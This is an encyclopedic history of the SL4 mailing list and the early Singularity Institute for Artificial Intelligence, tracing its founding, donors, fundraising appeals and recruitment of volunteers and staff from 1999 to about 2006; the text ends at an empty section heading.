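# The SL4 mailing list and the early Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence

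## How the list and the institute began, 1999 to 2000

SL4 was an email discussion list about the most radical prospects of technology, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) that would surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, opened it in February 2000. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a US nonprofit, with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel, who by September had married Atkins and taken his name. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. The surviving emails suggest that it found its first backers on an older list rather than on SL4.

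### The Extropians and their terms

That older list belonged to the Extropians, an online group of the 1990s. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes its members as techno-optimist, transhumanist libertarians. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the present limits of the human body and mind. The group's prominent members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Yudkowsky.

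Much of the discussion in these circles was about the Singularity. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. Yudkowsky and SIAI used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky meant to reach it through a "seed AI", a program that starts out less able than a human but understands its own design, improves it, and then uses the added intelligence to improve it again. He used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. In a 2001 notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he described it more technically as "goal architectures for benevolence".

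SL4 is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky devised to rank how radical a future a person can consider calmly. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation in Palo Alto, California, publicised the scale in a short notice, *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, and suggested that readers have found their own level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones look flaky. In October 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) explained in a reply to the Extropians, *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, that he had meant the levels to describe what a person can take in stride, although many people had come to use them for what fascinated them. Someone at the second level should be able to think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". A list named after the fourth level was therefore for people who were no longer startled by the idea of a superhuman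 intelligence.

### The call for a foundation

The idea of an institute is older than SL4. On 23 March 1999, in *NOW*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians what he thought needed doing, starting with a foundation to turn the design in his paper "Coding a Transhuman AI", first published in 1998, into working code. "A few $M in seed money" would be enough to start. The foundation could then pay Yudkowsky, and perhaps a few others, to finish the design. It could also hire someone to ask the major "Silicon Tycoons" for more money, and run an open-source website to recruit programmers on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

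Yudkowsky believed that some wealthy people read the Extropians list and that the first money might come from them. More than ten months before SL4 existed, he asked them to post anonymously, through a member they trusted, what they would like to fund and roughly how much they might commit.

Yudkowsky made two more requests in the same message. One was for a general "Singularity Foundation", modelled on the Extropians' own organisation, the Extropy Institute. The foundation would give donors somewhere to send money and might later pay for awards and events. The other was for a restricted mailing list where people who wanted to bring about the Singularity could discuss business and reveal their personal finances. Yudkowsky wrote that he would set up the list himself at OneList, a mailing-list service, if nobody offered to host it by Sunday.

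### The Singularitarian list

Yudkowsky announced the list on 5 April. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked subscribers not to post before the official launch on 11 April 1999. Later chronologies often give the wrong month, including the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, which dates the launch to March. The error goes back to Yudkowsky's own charter for the list, which gives the launch as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999". In 1999, 11 March was a Thursday and 11 April was a Sunday. A launch on 11 March would also have come twelve days before the message in which he asked for such a list.

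Yudkowsky called the Extropians list the "original parent" of the new Singularitarian list. He complained that the Extropians list had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. He intended the new list to fix these problems. Its members would pool their time, brains, influence and money, and he would personally approve each of them. He most wanted to attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers. He thought Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money, so he expected to relax his standards enough to admit "any random millionaire" with a passing interest.

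The list's practical focus came with a near-ban on argument. Members could not debate whether a future was desirable in principle, or discuss philosophy, ethics or the Singularity as such. Yudkowsky sent them back to the Extropians list for those subjects. Most posts were to be announcements. In the full list of topics, he allowed a member to publish an opinion piece, another member to respond and the author to answer once. Anyone who wanted to continue had to move to the Extropians list or write an article of equal quality and wait at least a week. He also provided a subject tag, JOIN, for newcomers to say who they were, which projects interested them and what resources they could contribute. New members of SL4 later introduced themselves in JOIN posts too.

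### "The Plan to Singularity"

Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians in June 1999, in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project*, that he had begun to map a path from the existing software industry to his AI design. He added that a futurist sees possibilities where a Singularitarian sees goals. According to Timelines, members of the Singularitarian list heard of the project on 17 September, under the working title "Creating the Singularity". Yudkowsky (2000) announced the finished document to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, in *SITE*, as "The Plan to Singularity".

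Yudkowsky wanted AI built quickly because he thought it was the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology was the most likely means of wiping out the human race. A seed AI therefore had to arrive before a nanotechnological war. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005. Yudkowsky did not think a private team could work fast enough, so he planned for volunteers to build the core of the AI as open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. An industry would grow around it by selling a more modest benefit, cheaper and more reliable programming.

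A nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would coordinate the effort. It combined the roles of two bodies that Yudkowsky had asked for in March 1999, one to build the AI and one to receive donations. He gave three reasons: the work would go faster with full-time staff, some steps, such as renting supercomputers, would need large sums, and well-wishers should have an obvious place to send tax-deductible gifts. He expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor or won grants. He thought the best source of money would be private foundations at first and Silicon Valley millionaires later. He did not count on small donors, since even institutions that seek them typically get 80 per cent of their money from a few large givers.

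All of this was public five weeks before the first message on SL4, so the plan for an institute, including its likely size and sources of income, cannot have come out of discussions there. Yudkowsky had worked it out in front of subscribers to the two earlier lists, and the document included an invitation to the Singularitarian list for readers who wanted to help.

### What SL4 was for

The first SL4 email dates from 6 February 2000, according to Timelines. More than twenty years later, an early member recalled in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky had complained on the Extropians list that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many shock levels above what they know. SL4 then split off so that people could talk coherently about "the most shocking stuff". The member is unsure of dates, placing the start of the institute only "somewhere along the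 way", but the account of the list's purpose fits its name.

SL4 had a narrower subject than the Extropians list, which welcomed libertarian politics and every kind of futurism. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said that it preferred advanced topics to the basics and was moderated to keep it that way. He was writing two years after the list began, and it may have been less strict in its first months.

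SL4 also differed from the Singularitarian list, since people on SL4 could argue about the future for its own sake. On 12 March 2000, for example, a member posted a *Washington Post* article on Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies might cause something like human extinction within two generations. Three weeks later Greg A (2000) answered in *Re: [SL4] washington post article* that "social automation" could extend human control of the universe while preserving basic human traits, and mentioned that his own company was developing suitable technology. Neither man wrote anything about founding an institute, and under Yudkowsky's charter for the Singularitarians most of this exchange would have gone to the Extropians.

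One thread is very little evidence of what people wrote on SL4 between February and July 2000, and it doesn't settle whether anyone there discussed the coming institute.

### How the founders met

How the founders met is much clearer. On 14 September 2000, Sabine Atkins (2000) introduced herself to the Extropians mailing list in *Introducing another Atkins*. She had read the list since the end of 1998 but rarely posted, and had met her husband Brian "on this list". She was a foreign-language correspondent from Fürth in Bavaria who had moved to the United States in July and was now one of SIAI's directors.

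The evidence for how Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky met is second-hand. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog post from November 2005, reproduces Wikipedia's article on the institute as it then stood. According to that article, the two men met on the Extropians' list, where both had taken part for several years. An unsigned encyclopedia article is weak evidence, but what Atkins posted at the time is consistent with it. In May 2000 he was writing to the Extropians as a regular who knew what the list had already discussed. If the two men had shared a list for several years before the institute was founded, it cannot have been SL4, which was five months old at the founding.

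The institute's founding donors, the Atkinses, therefore came from the Extropians list rather than SL4. Both read SL4 once SIAI existed. Sabine mentioned it in her September message, and on 2 October Brian Atkins (2000) forwarded an SL4 post to the Extropians list under the heading *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*. Neither message shows when they started reading SL4.

The future founders also had a place to meet in person. On 19–21 May 2000 the Foresight Institute held a weekend in Palo Alto called "Confronting Singularity". The programme, *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), included a session by Peter Voss on the risks of "run-away AI", one on robotics with Bostrom and one by Hanson on the economics of the Singularity. Yudkowsky hurried out a new version of his AI design for the event. In *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians on 18 May that he would take it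 to Foresight if he could print it, and he signed as a member of the Extropy Institute and a Senior Associate of Foresight.

Brian Atkins went too. A week later, in *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference*, Atkins (2000) called the weekend great for networking, funding and meeting people, but complained that very few of the participants wanted to accelerate the Singularity and that Foresight itself seemed interested only in nanotechnology. He did not mention plans for a new organisation, but two months later SIAI set out to fill the gap he had described.

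### July 2000

Accounts agree that the institute was founded in July 2000 but differ on the day. The 2005 copy of the Wikipedia article gives 22 July and places the founding in Atlanta, Georgia, while Timelines gives 27 July. The articles of incorporation could settle the matter, but the Wikipedia article refers to them without quoting a date, and Yudkowsky's own note in the Plan gives only "July 2000". The Wikipedia article names Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins as the founders, while Timelines adds Sabine.

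The new institute soon dropped much of the Plan. In a note he added to the document, Yudkowsky explained that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a project with fewer resources. A private research team would now design the AI in three stages, without open-source development and perhaps without an AI industry. He kept the older strategy as a fallback.

By September the founders were using their titles on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky signed as Research Fellow, the paid position that supported his full-time work, and Brian Atkins as Director. Yudkowsky told a critic who wanted to know what they were about, "We're here to build the superintelligence," in a message that Atkins quoted.

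### Contact and recruitment

The people around SIAI moved between several lists and also met in person, which makes it hard to credit any one place with bringing them in. For example, when Samantha Atkins, a software developer unrelated to Brian, joined the Extropians list in September 2000, Sabine Atkins greeted her as someone whose messages she already read on SL4 and whom she remembered from a session Yudkowsky had held on his Plan. According to the SL4 chat page, there was still "considerable overlap" in 2004 between the people in its chat room and those in the Extropians' room.

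Posts that a person made on SL4 before joining SIAI show only that the person had contact with the list. Claiming that the list recruited someone requires either that person's statement that it did or their direct reply to an appeal that the institute or its founders had made on SL4.

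## How the institute found donors

Brian and Sabine Atkins, whom Yudkowsky knew from the Extropians list, were SIAI's first backers. They paid for his $24,000-a-year Research Fellowship and let him live rent-free on property they owned. Yudkowsky gave these details in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002), when the support ended. If the couple paid at that rate from July 2000 to October 2002, the stipend alone cost them about $54,000.

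SIAI began accepting donations from the public on 8 April 2001. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that the institute had become a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so American donors could deduct their gifts from their taxable income. They could pay by cheque or PayPal. Yudkowsky also sent the news to the Foresight Institute, which posted it on its website, where it reached nanotechnology supporters who may not have read either of his mailing lists.

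In November 2002, Yudkowsky's income still came from one couple, the Atkinses, even though the institute was receiving new donations. He was both a director of SIAI and its Research Fellow, and by late 2002 the institute had a rule, not required by law, that only gifts earmarked for the fellowship could be used to pay him. All other gifts went into a main fund, which was still growing that November.

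### The appeal of November 2002

That month Brian Atkins wrote that "a long series of personal financial issues" had forced him and Sabine to stop giving SIAI material support. They would stay on the board, and he stressed that they still thought the institute was well worth helping. He added that the main fund and SIAI's plans should not suffer, but that the fellowship needed another source of money.

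Yudkowsky gave the details on 7 November. He had some savings, and an earlier major donor, whom he did not name, had paid for November through February. He estimated that replacing everything the Atkinses had provided would cost about $32,000 a year, which implies the free housing was worth roughly $8,000. He could survive on $24,000 but would probably have to give up conferences. If no money came, he would live on his savings until they ran dangerously low and then look for a job that left him some mental energy for the Singularity. He would consider that a failure, because he did not think anyone could do the work part-time.

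Yudkowsky now thought individuals were the most likely donors, although in "The Plan to Singularity" he had put foundations first. He wrote that most big foundations had interests too narrow for a "maverick" project like SIAI. They also worked in long funding cycles, so a successful application would bring in no money for many months, and their committees were made up of people "afraid of looking foolish to each other".

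He was still open to foundation funding. The fellowship was a specific project with an immediate need, which improved his chances, and he had already asked someone to consider nominating him to Ashoka, an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs. He also asked for lists of small foundations and donor-advised funds where one or two founders could decide quickly. Individual donors could decide alone, so he asked readers to suggest people who were both reachable and likely to be interested, rather than wish for help from someone like Bill Gates. He asked readers to approach any friends or associates among them directly.

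An appeal of this kind relies on who its readers know, so it matters which list received it. The known copy is in the Extropians list archive, and it is unclear whether Yudkowsky also sent it to SL4. SL4's monthly chat had begun about nine hours before the appeal, and Yudkowsky had advertised the chat to the Extropians too, so some people probably followed both lists. SL4 members could plausibly have heard of the appeal, but this doesn't show that any of them donated because of it.

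### Advice from the Extropians

The discussion that followed was largely about how to impress funders. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, replied the same day. He advised Yudkowsky to list what he had accomplished in the past year or two, compare it with his earlier goals, and set new goals for the next 12 to 24 months, because potential funders would want to see this. Finney also suggested again that Yudkowsky get a degree, an idea Yudkowsky had rejected before. He wrote that Drexler had needed to get one too, and that credentials, sadly, often count for more than the quality of ideas.

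Yudkowsky (2002), in *The nature of academia*, drew the opposite lesson from Drexler's case. People who had mocked nanotechnology without offering any numbers had kept doing so after Drexler earned his doctorate, and the Foresight Institute had stayed marginal. Yudkowsky expected a doctorate to take him four to eight years, after which sceptics would ask for experimental proof instead, and he thought only a working AI could provide that. He wrote that "the strength of seed AI is the theory," and that readers would either understand it or not. If SIAI needed someone with a doctorate, he thought it could recruit one.

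Several members thought this missed the practical problem. Brett Paatsch agreed that the idea mattered more than the person, but said Yudkowsky still had to present it well to the people who choose what to fund. Paatsch thought they might need reassurance that they would not look silly for passing a proposal to their superiors. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had mentioned detailed, well-referenced writing. John Grigg quoted a member called Rafal, who thought that such writing, close to a grant proposal, would bring in more money than a doctorate. Rafal also wanted a research programme with interim goals that Yudkowsky could show he had met.

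Yudkowsky told Sandberg that he was thinking like an academic, and that the theory needed only enough people who understood it to help build a seed AI. Sandberg traced the dispute to their old disagreement about how hard building one would be. If Yudkowsky was right, the important thing was a skilled enough group. Yudkowsky's position also suited a search for individual donors, since one convinced person could pay for the whole fellowship without persuading a committee.

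Yudkowsky found further support, although it is unclear who provided it in 2003. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's analysis of the institute's tax filings, found that SIAI paid him grants for AI research from 2002 to 2005. According to the filings, the grants included no "public funds" because he was also an officer. This probably refers to the rule against paying him from gifts that donors had not earmarked. It can hardly mean that members of the public paid nothing, since by 2004 SIAI was openly asking them to fund his salary.

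According to the rosier account in the Wikipedia article reproduced in *Yudkowsky*, 2002 was SIAI's best year yet and funding had doubled every year since the founding. The article gives no sums and leaves out the Atkinses' withdrawal, so it is a poor guide to how secure the institute was.

### The donors of spring 2004

The first detailed account of the donors dates from 18 May 2004, when Tyler Emerson, the new executive director, posted SIAI's first bulletin to SL4. In *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) thanked everyone who had given in March and April. The two-month sums below assume that each monthly donor gave twice.

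| Donor | Type of gift | Two-month sum |
|---|---|---|
| Edwin Evans | Major | $7,000 |
| Mikko Rauhala | Major | $1,200 |
| Jason Joachim | $150 a month | $300 |
| David Hansen | $100 a month | $200 |
| Jason Abu-Aitah, Aaron McBride and Ashley Thomas | $10 a month each | $60 |
| Michael Wilson | One-time | $200 |
| Anonymous | One-time | $200 |
| Total | | $9,160 |

Evans gave over three quarters of the total, and he and Rauhala together gave almost 90 per cent. This is close to the 80 per cent that Yudkowsky had described in the Plan as the typical share from large donors. Emerson still asked every supporter to become a regular donor, "whether it is $10 or $1,000".

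Regular gifts were predictable but few. The five monthly donors gave a total of $280 a month, most of it from Joachim and Hansen. That came to $3,360 a year, or 14 per cent of the cost of the fellowship the Atkinses had paid for. The comparison may overstate the monthly donors' support for Yudkowsky, because Emerson did not indicate which gifts, if any, they had earmarked for him.

The bulletin shows that SIAI used SL4 to report to its supporters and ask them for more donations, but it does not show that the list had brought them in. Emerson posted it after the donors had given, and he did not explain how any of them had found the institute. No SL4 post by Evans is known, although he could have read the list without posting. There is also no evidence that Rauhala or any of the monthly donors gave in response to an appeal on SL4. One donor, Wilson, joined SIAI as a researcher two weeks after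 the bulletin.

The uncertainty about Evans matters most because he became one of the institute's largest donors. According to Timelines, he and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, offered to match other people's donations up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors* lists Edwin Daniel Evans, almost certainly the same man, at $639,196, including matching funds his gifts brought in. If SL4 led him to SIAI, the list brought the institute far more money than the small gifts of 2004.

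### The challenge grant of 2004

In the same bulletin, Emerson announced a plan to pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary" while he worked on the theory of Friendly AI. SIAI would first collect pledges totaling $10,000 from major donors. It would then have 90 days to raise another $10,000 from everyone else, with the major donors matching each gift. Joachim, already the largest monthly donor, made the first pledge, of $2,000. If the plan fully succeeded, it would raise $20,000, which was $4,000 less than the Atkinses' annual stipend.

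According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, the campaign ran from July to October and raised $35,000. That would have covered the $32,000 Yudkowsky estimated for a year's support. The article does not explain how a campaign designed to yield $20,000 brought in so much more. The major donors may have increased their limit, or people may have kept giving after the match ran out. It is also unclear whether the $35,000 includes the matching money.

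The tax filings are compatible with a successful campaign but cannot confirm the sum raised. *SIAI—An Examination* puts the institute's balance at the end of 2004 at about $32,450, which reflects all of the year's income and spending, not just one fundraiser.

By October members of SL4 were discussing donations under the heading "SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow". On 22 October Robin Lee Powell and Jeff Medina argued over whether Yudkowsky could look to academia for support, as the Extropians had two years before. Powell thought Yudkowsky's lack of a doctorate largely ruled this out. Medina disagreed, since many journals hide authors' names from reviewers and the physicist Freeman Dyson had held a professorship without a doctorate. Medina suggested that Yudkowsky could get a doctorate if he needed one. The living stipend that doctoral students receive might leave him better placed to do his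 research than donations did, and a few universities would even award the degree for work he had already published.

The thread is good evidence that people on SL4 discussed SIAI's need for money. It dates from about the time the campaign ended, but neither man wrote that he had given or would give, so it doesn't show how much of the $35,000 came from the list. The Wikipedia article describes SIAI's main donors only as transhumanists and futurists who feared a rogue AI more than weapons of mass destruction. There were such people on SL4, on the Extropians list and at Foresight's gatherings.

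SIAI also made it easier to give. In 2004 Michael Roy Ames, a volunteer, formed a Canadian branch so that donors there could claim tax relief. In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where, according to the same article, dozens of its donors and supporters lived.

### Peter Thiel's matching gift

Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal, changed the scale of the institute's fundraising. According to Timelines, he offered to match donations up to $100,000 from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, and other donors gave enough to claim the full amount. His share alone would have paid for Yudkowsky's old fellowship for more than four years. Thiel joined SIAI's board of advisors on 13 February 2006, and he and later his foundation remained important funders until 2015.

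The best evidence of how SIAI won Thiel over is a correction from Emerson. In the spring of 2006 a blogger who campaigned for longer human lives credited Emerson with turning the institute from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional organisation, and presented Thiel's support as the culmination. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* records Emerson's objection. He said that Thiel had become involved partly because SIAI's vision and objectives impressed him, and especially because of Yudkowsky's work. Emerson had an interest in promoting the institute, but he was turning down credit for himself, which makes his account more believable. He did not mention SL4 or any other mailing list, and Thiel could have come across Yudkowsky's ideas in his papers, at a talk or through a mutual acquaintance.

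The match still depended on other people, who had to give $100,000 in two months, almost three times what the 2004 campaign had reportedly raised over a longer period. Some of them may well have been the same transhumanists and futurists who had supported SIAI before. But the institute soon relied less on them. *SIAI—An Examination* found that donations rose markedly from 2006 because of new large donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The paper acknowledges that it was badly wrong to assume at first that SIAI lived on many small gifts from futurism enthusiasts.

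## How volunteers and staff came to the institute

Few of SIAI's readers could pay a researcher's salary, but many could offer their time. The surviving emails suggest a path from reader to staff member in which a person read the institute's papers or the SL4 archive, joined the list, posted an introduction, offered a skill, did unpaid work and received a title. There is some evidence for each step, but no single person's record covers them all.

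### JOIN posts

Yudkowsky had introduced JOIN posts on the Singularitarian list partly to find out what resources newcomers could contribute. On SL4 they probably also helped members follow one another's arguments. Wei Dai, a cryptographic engineer, borrowed the practice for his own list, which discussed the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai explained, in a message quoted in Len Wojcik's reply, that he often had trouble understanding posts there because some writers assumed a background in a field he could not identify and others were cranks. If each member posted a short biography, readers could look up what background a writer was assuming.

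Norm Wilson, the founder of a small company called NorKen Technologies, offered help when he introduced himself to SL4 on 8 May 2003 (Wilson, 2003, *JOIN*). He wrote that he had been "lurking", or reading without posting, for several years. He had first come across the Singularity by clicking a Yahoo link labelled "What is the meaning of life?", and had occasionally browsed the SL4 archive since then. "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which Yudkowsky had announced on SL4 in April 2002, renewed his interest. It was the most detailed public account of Yudkowsky's theory of AI.

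Wilson's company specialised in parsing, the analysis of text in a formal language so that a computer can act on it. He offered to help build experimental programming languages, languages for representing knowledge, and small interpreters to run them. He thought such languages were useful even before anyone automated them, because writing a problem down rigorously was a good part of solving it.

Eight days before Wilson's post, Yudkowsky had told the list that SIAI needed exceptionally able programmers. Wilson did not mention this appeal. He credited the paper and offered his help to any SL4 member working on general AI, not to SIAI in particular. His post shows that the institute's writing could turn a silent reader into a willing helper. It is not known whether anyone accepted his offer.

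If Wilson hoped to work on a programming language for SIAI, his timing was poor. In July 2001, the institute had launched Flare under Dmitriy Myshkin, an open-source language designed with seed AI in mind. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article in *Yudkowsky*, SIAI quietly shelved Flare within a year because it had concluded that inventing a new language for AI only reflected ignorance of the theory. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003, the year Wilson joined the list.

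### Work for volunteers

In "The Plan to Singularity", Yudkowsky wanted volunteers to write the core of the AI. After SIAI chose a private research team and dropped Flare, volunteers had much less technical work to do. Most known requests for help from 2002 to 2004 were about publicity.

Yudkowsky also looked for helpers outside SL4. On 28 August 2002, he sent the Extropians a message titled *Anyone going to Worldcon?* (Yudkowsky, 2002), asking for someone to hand out flyers at a science-fiction convention in San Jose. Vinge was to be the guest of honour, and Yudkowsky wanted a few hundred flyers distributed, especially in the rooms where Vinge was speaking. He offered to pay for the printing if necessary and admitted that he had thought of asking only at the last minute.

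SIAI soon organised its volunteers more formally. Nine days after the flyer request, it appointed Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator. On 1 October, Yudkowsky told the Extropians about a large set of new introductory pages, including "Why Work Toward the Singularity", a list of frequently asked questions and 12 short articles, one on activism (*Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, 2002). SIAI announced a separate mailing list for volunteers on 7 October, according to Timelines.

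The new list gave SL4 readers who wanted to help another place to discuss the work. Some of the best evidence of how people moved from SL4 to the new list may have been in the volunteers' messages, which the SL4 archive would not include.

Rovner was probably unpaid. The Wikipedia article describes him as a full-time coordinator from 2002, but it also calls Emerson, hired a year and a half later, the second full-time employee. If Yudkowsky was the first, Rovner cannot have been an employee. In May 2004 Emerson also listed Rovner among the volunteers and singled him out for making "tangible progress each week for eight weeks".

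By then the volunteers met every Sunday evening in a chat room to plan their work. Emerson thanked nine of them by name for their help in March and April, including Rovner, Anissimov, Nick Hay, Tommy McCabe and Michael Roy Ames.

Their next big project was a website called "3 Laws Unsafe". SIAI timed it for the release of the film *I, Robot*, based on Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that must obey three moral laws. SIAI planned to use the site to discuss whether such laws could make an AI moral. Emerson appealed for designers, writers and people who could help the site rank highly in searches related to the film. The site opened on 14 July 2004, two days before the film. It was widely discussed, and the popular technology site Slashdot linked to it.

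Emerson posted this appeal to SL4 as part of the institute's bulletin. A volunteer who replied to it would count as recruited through the list, but no such reply is known. The nine people he thanked were already helping before he posted it. He also asked readers to tell others about SIAI, since the movement grew "by word of mouth". A newcomer could easily have heard of the institute from an SL4 member without reading the list.

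Offers of help did not always work out. Skilled projects often attract more volunteers than they can use, as Foresight did. In a comment on *SIAI call for skilled volunteers*, a later appeal on the website LessWrong, one person recalled that their first attempt at volunteering for Yudkowsky had "ended badly" for outside and personal reasons. They had not seriously considered trying again, mostly because they found the institute's short-term goals hard to understand.

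Others stayed in touch for years. In December 2009 Thomas McCabe, probably the Tommy McCabe whom Emerson had thanked, forwarded *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* from LessWrong to SL4. LessWrong had by then become an important source of recruits. The projects had also changed, and fellows could work on decision theory and academic papers as well as popular writing and websites.

### The search for programmers

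The institute found it harder to recruit people to build the AI than to publicise it. On 30 April 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to SL4 that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". According to Timelines, he also hoped to write a book on the theory and practice of rationality that would attract the attention of such programmers. This suggests he did not expect to find enough of them among his existing readers, even though SL4 had been running for more than three years.

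*My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes much the same feeling from an early member's side. In this account, many people on the list came to believe that advanced AI would be dangerous but concluded they were "all too stupid to help". The member remembers frustrating Yudkowsky so much with attempts at Bayesian reasoning, the use of probability to update beliefs on new evidence, that he wrote a whole guide to it. Yudkowsky did publish an introduction to the subject in 2003. The memoir is informal and partly self-mocking, but it describes a real obstacle, since a reader could accept every argument on SL4 and still have nothing to contribute to the research.

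In May 2004 Emerson wrote on SL4 that SIAI was ready to start forming its development team, but not to build anything. Its policy was not to begin a project that might endanger humanity until it had proved that the result would be good for everyone, and the theory of Friendly AI was still unfinished. Yudkowsky was one of the team's two confirmed members. Emerson was looking for Singularitarians with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science, and said that suitable volunteers might be able to start immediately, part-time or full-time.

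He asked candidates to read the requirements first, on a page called "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer". The page was on the SL4 wiki, which belonged to the list and not to the institute. Anyone considering applying therefore had to visit SL4's site, and a list member browsing the wiki could come across the job by chance. This is the closest practical link between the list and SIAI's hiring. It does not show whether people came to SIAI through the list or to the list through SIAI, because the bulletin also sent supporters who had found SIAI elsewhere to SL4's pages.

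The Wikipedia article dates a document called "Becoming a Seed AI Programmer" to 1 June 2004, two weeks after Emerson's bulletin. It was presumably a version of the same text, written for people outside the list.

The requirements were demanding enough to discourage some readers. One later complained that a document of this kind had several pages on how even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, followed by a note that the team would probably work in Java, a very common programming language. The institute knew of the problem, since more than one capable person had held back from contacting it for fear of not being "good enough". Yudkowsky thought a high standard made sense because he believed a badly designed AI could be catastrophic.

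By 2005 people who wanted to build a seed AI also had a smaller list, "seedaiwannabees". That September, Justin Corwin moved one of its discussions to SL4 to include the wider readership there (*Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, 2005). In the part he forwarded, Michael Wilson, by then an SIAI researcher, doubted the value of a large programming team. If others there agreed with Wilson, the institute had only a few places to fill.

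### Tyler Emerson

Tyler Emerson is the staff member SIAI is most likely to have found through SL4. Yudkowsky had told the list that the job was vacant, and Emerson was using the list before he got it. On 4 September 2003, he advertised a meeting at Stanford University in *The World's First Singularity Conference* (Emerson, 2003) and gave SL4 readers their own code for $50 off the normal $395 registration fee. The event was officially called the Accelerating Change Conference, but Emerson put "Singularity" in the subject line, so he evidently knew what would interest this audience.

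Emerson was then vice president of the Institute for Accelerating Change, which organised the conference. SIAI announced his appointment six months later, on 4 March 2004 according to his bulletin. The 2005 Wikipedia article gives 11 March as the day the institute hired him, but the bulletin is the better source for the announcement because Emerson published it only ten weeks afterwards. His new job covered management, marketing and fundraising, and he also aimed to build a larger and more cohesive community around the institute.

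His work on the conference could explain the appointment just as well. It gave him experience SIAI lacked and put him in contact with people the institute wanted to know. The speakers included Bostrom, inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, and Foresight Institute president Christine Peterson. All three joined SIAI's advisory board before the end of 2004. Yudkowsky or the Atkinses could have heard of Emerson through any of them or through the conference itself.

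It is also unclear when Emerson began reading SL4. His advertisement came four months after Yudkowsky's post about the vacancy, and he may not have seen that post. Without a reply to it or a statement from Emerson about how he got the job, the evidence shows only that he knew the list and that Yudkowsky had posted about the vacancy there.

### Michael Anissimov

Michael Anissimov was about 20 and had been an active volunteer for two years when SIAI named him advocacy director on 7 April 2004. In 2003 he had spoken for the institute at TransVision, the World Transhumanist Association's conference, held that year at Yale University. His position was part-time and involved representing SIAI at conferences, contacting other groups and writing for a wider audience. In August 2005 he moved to Santa Clara, California, where Yudkowsky lived, and the institute hired him full-time. He became media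 director in early 2009 and left in January 2013.

Anissimov was on SL4 by the time of his first appointment. On 22 March 2004, in *Re: Towards Human-level AI*, he asked whether anyone was going to a lecture at Stanford the next day by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research (Anissimov, 2004). He asked those going to email him privately, presumably so that they could meet. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, whose author later lived in Anissimov's group house, calls him an "SL4 longtimer".

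This description makes it plausible that he found the institute through the list, but he began volunteering in about the spring of 2002, and it is not clear that he was reading SL4 by then. Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Michael Anissimov* describes him as a director of the Immortality Institute, a nonprofit that promoted longer lives. People interested in life extension often knew about SIAI too, so he could have heard of it there. His two years of unpaid work explain his appointment better than membership of any list, since they had shown the institute what he could do.

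### Michael Wilson

Michael Wilson, a British software engineer with no known relation to Norm Wilson, became an associate researcher on 1 June 2004. He was SIAI's second official researcher, after Yudkowsky. A Michael Wilson, probably the same man, had given the institute $200 that spring.

Wilson's appointment came two weeks after Emerson advertised for programmers on SL4, but SIAI had probably chosen him before the advertisement appeared. Emerson had written that the team already had two confirmed members, and the second was most likely Wilson. Wilson could instead have been answering Yudkowsky's appeal of April 2003, although nothing is known to connect him with it.

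Wilson used SL4 after he joined the staff. In *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, posted on 1 October 2004, Wilson (2004) thanked Bostrom for sharing an essay on how evolution could lead to a bad future. The essay covered much of what Wilson had been trying to explain on the list. Wilson also hoped to hear Bostrom speak the following weekend at a meeting of ExtroBritannia, a British transhumanist group, so he, like Anissimov, had ways to meet the institute's supporters in person.

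### Ben Goertzel's title

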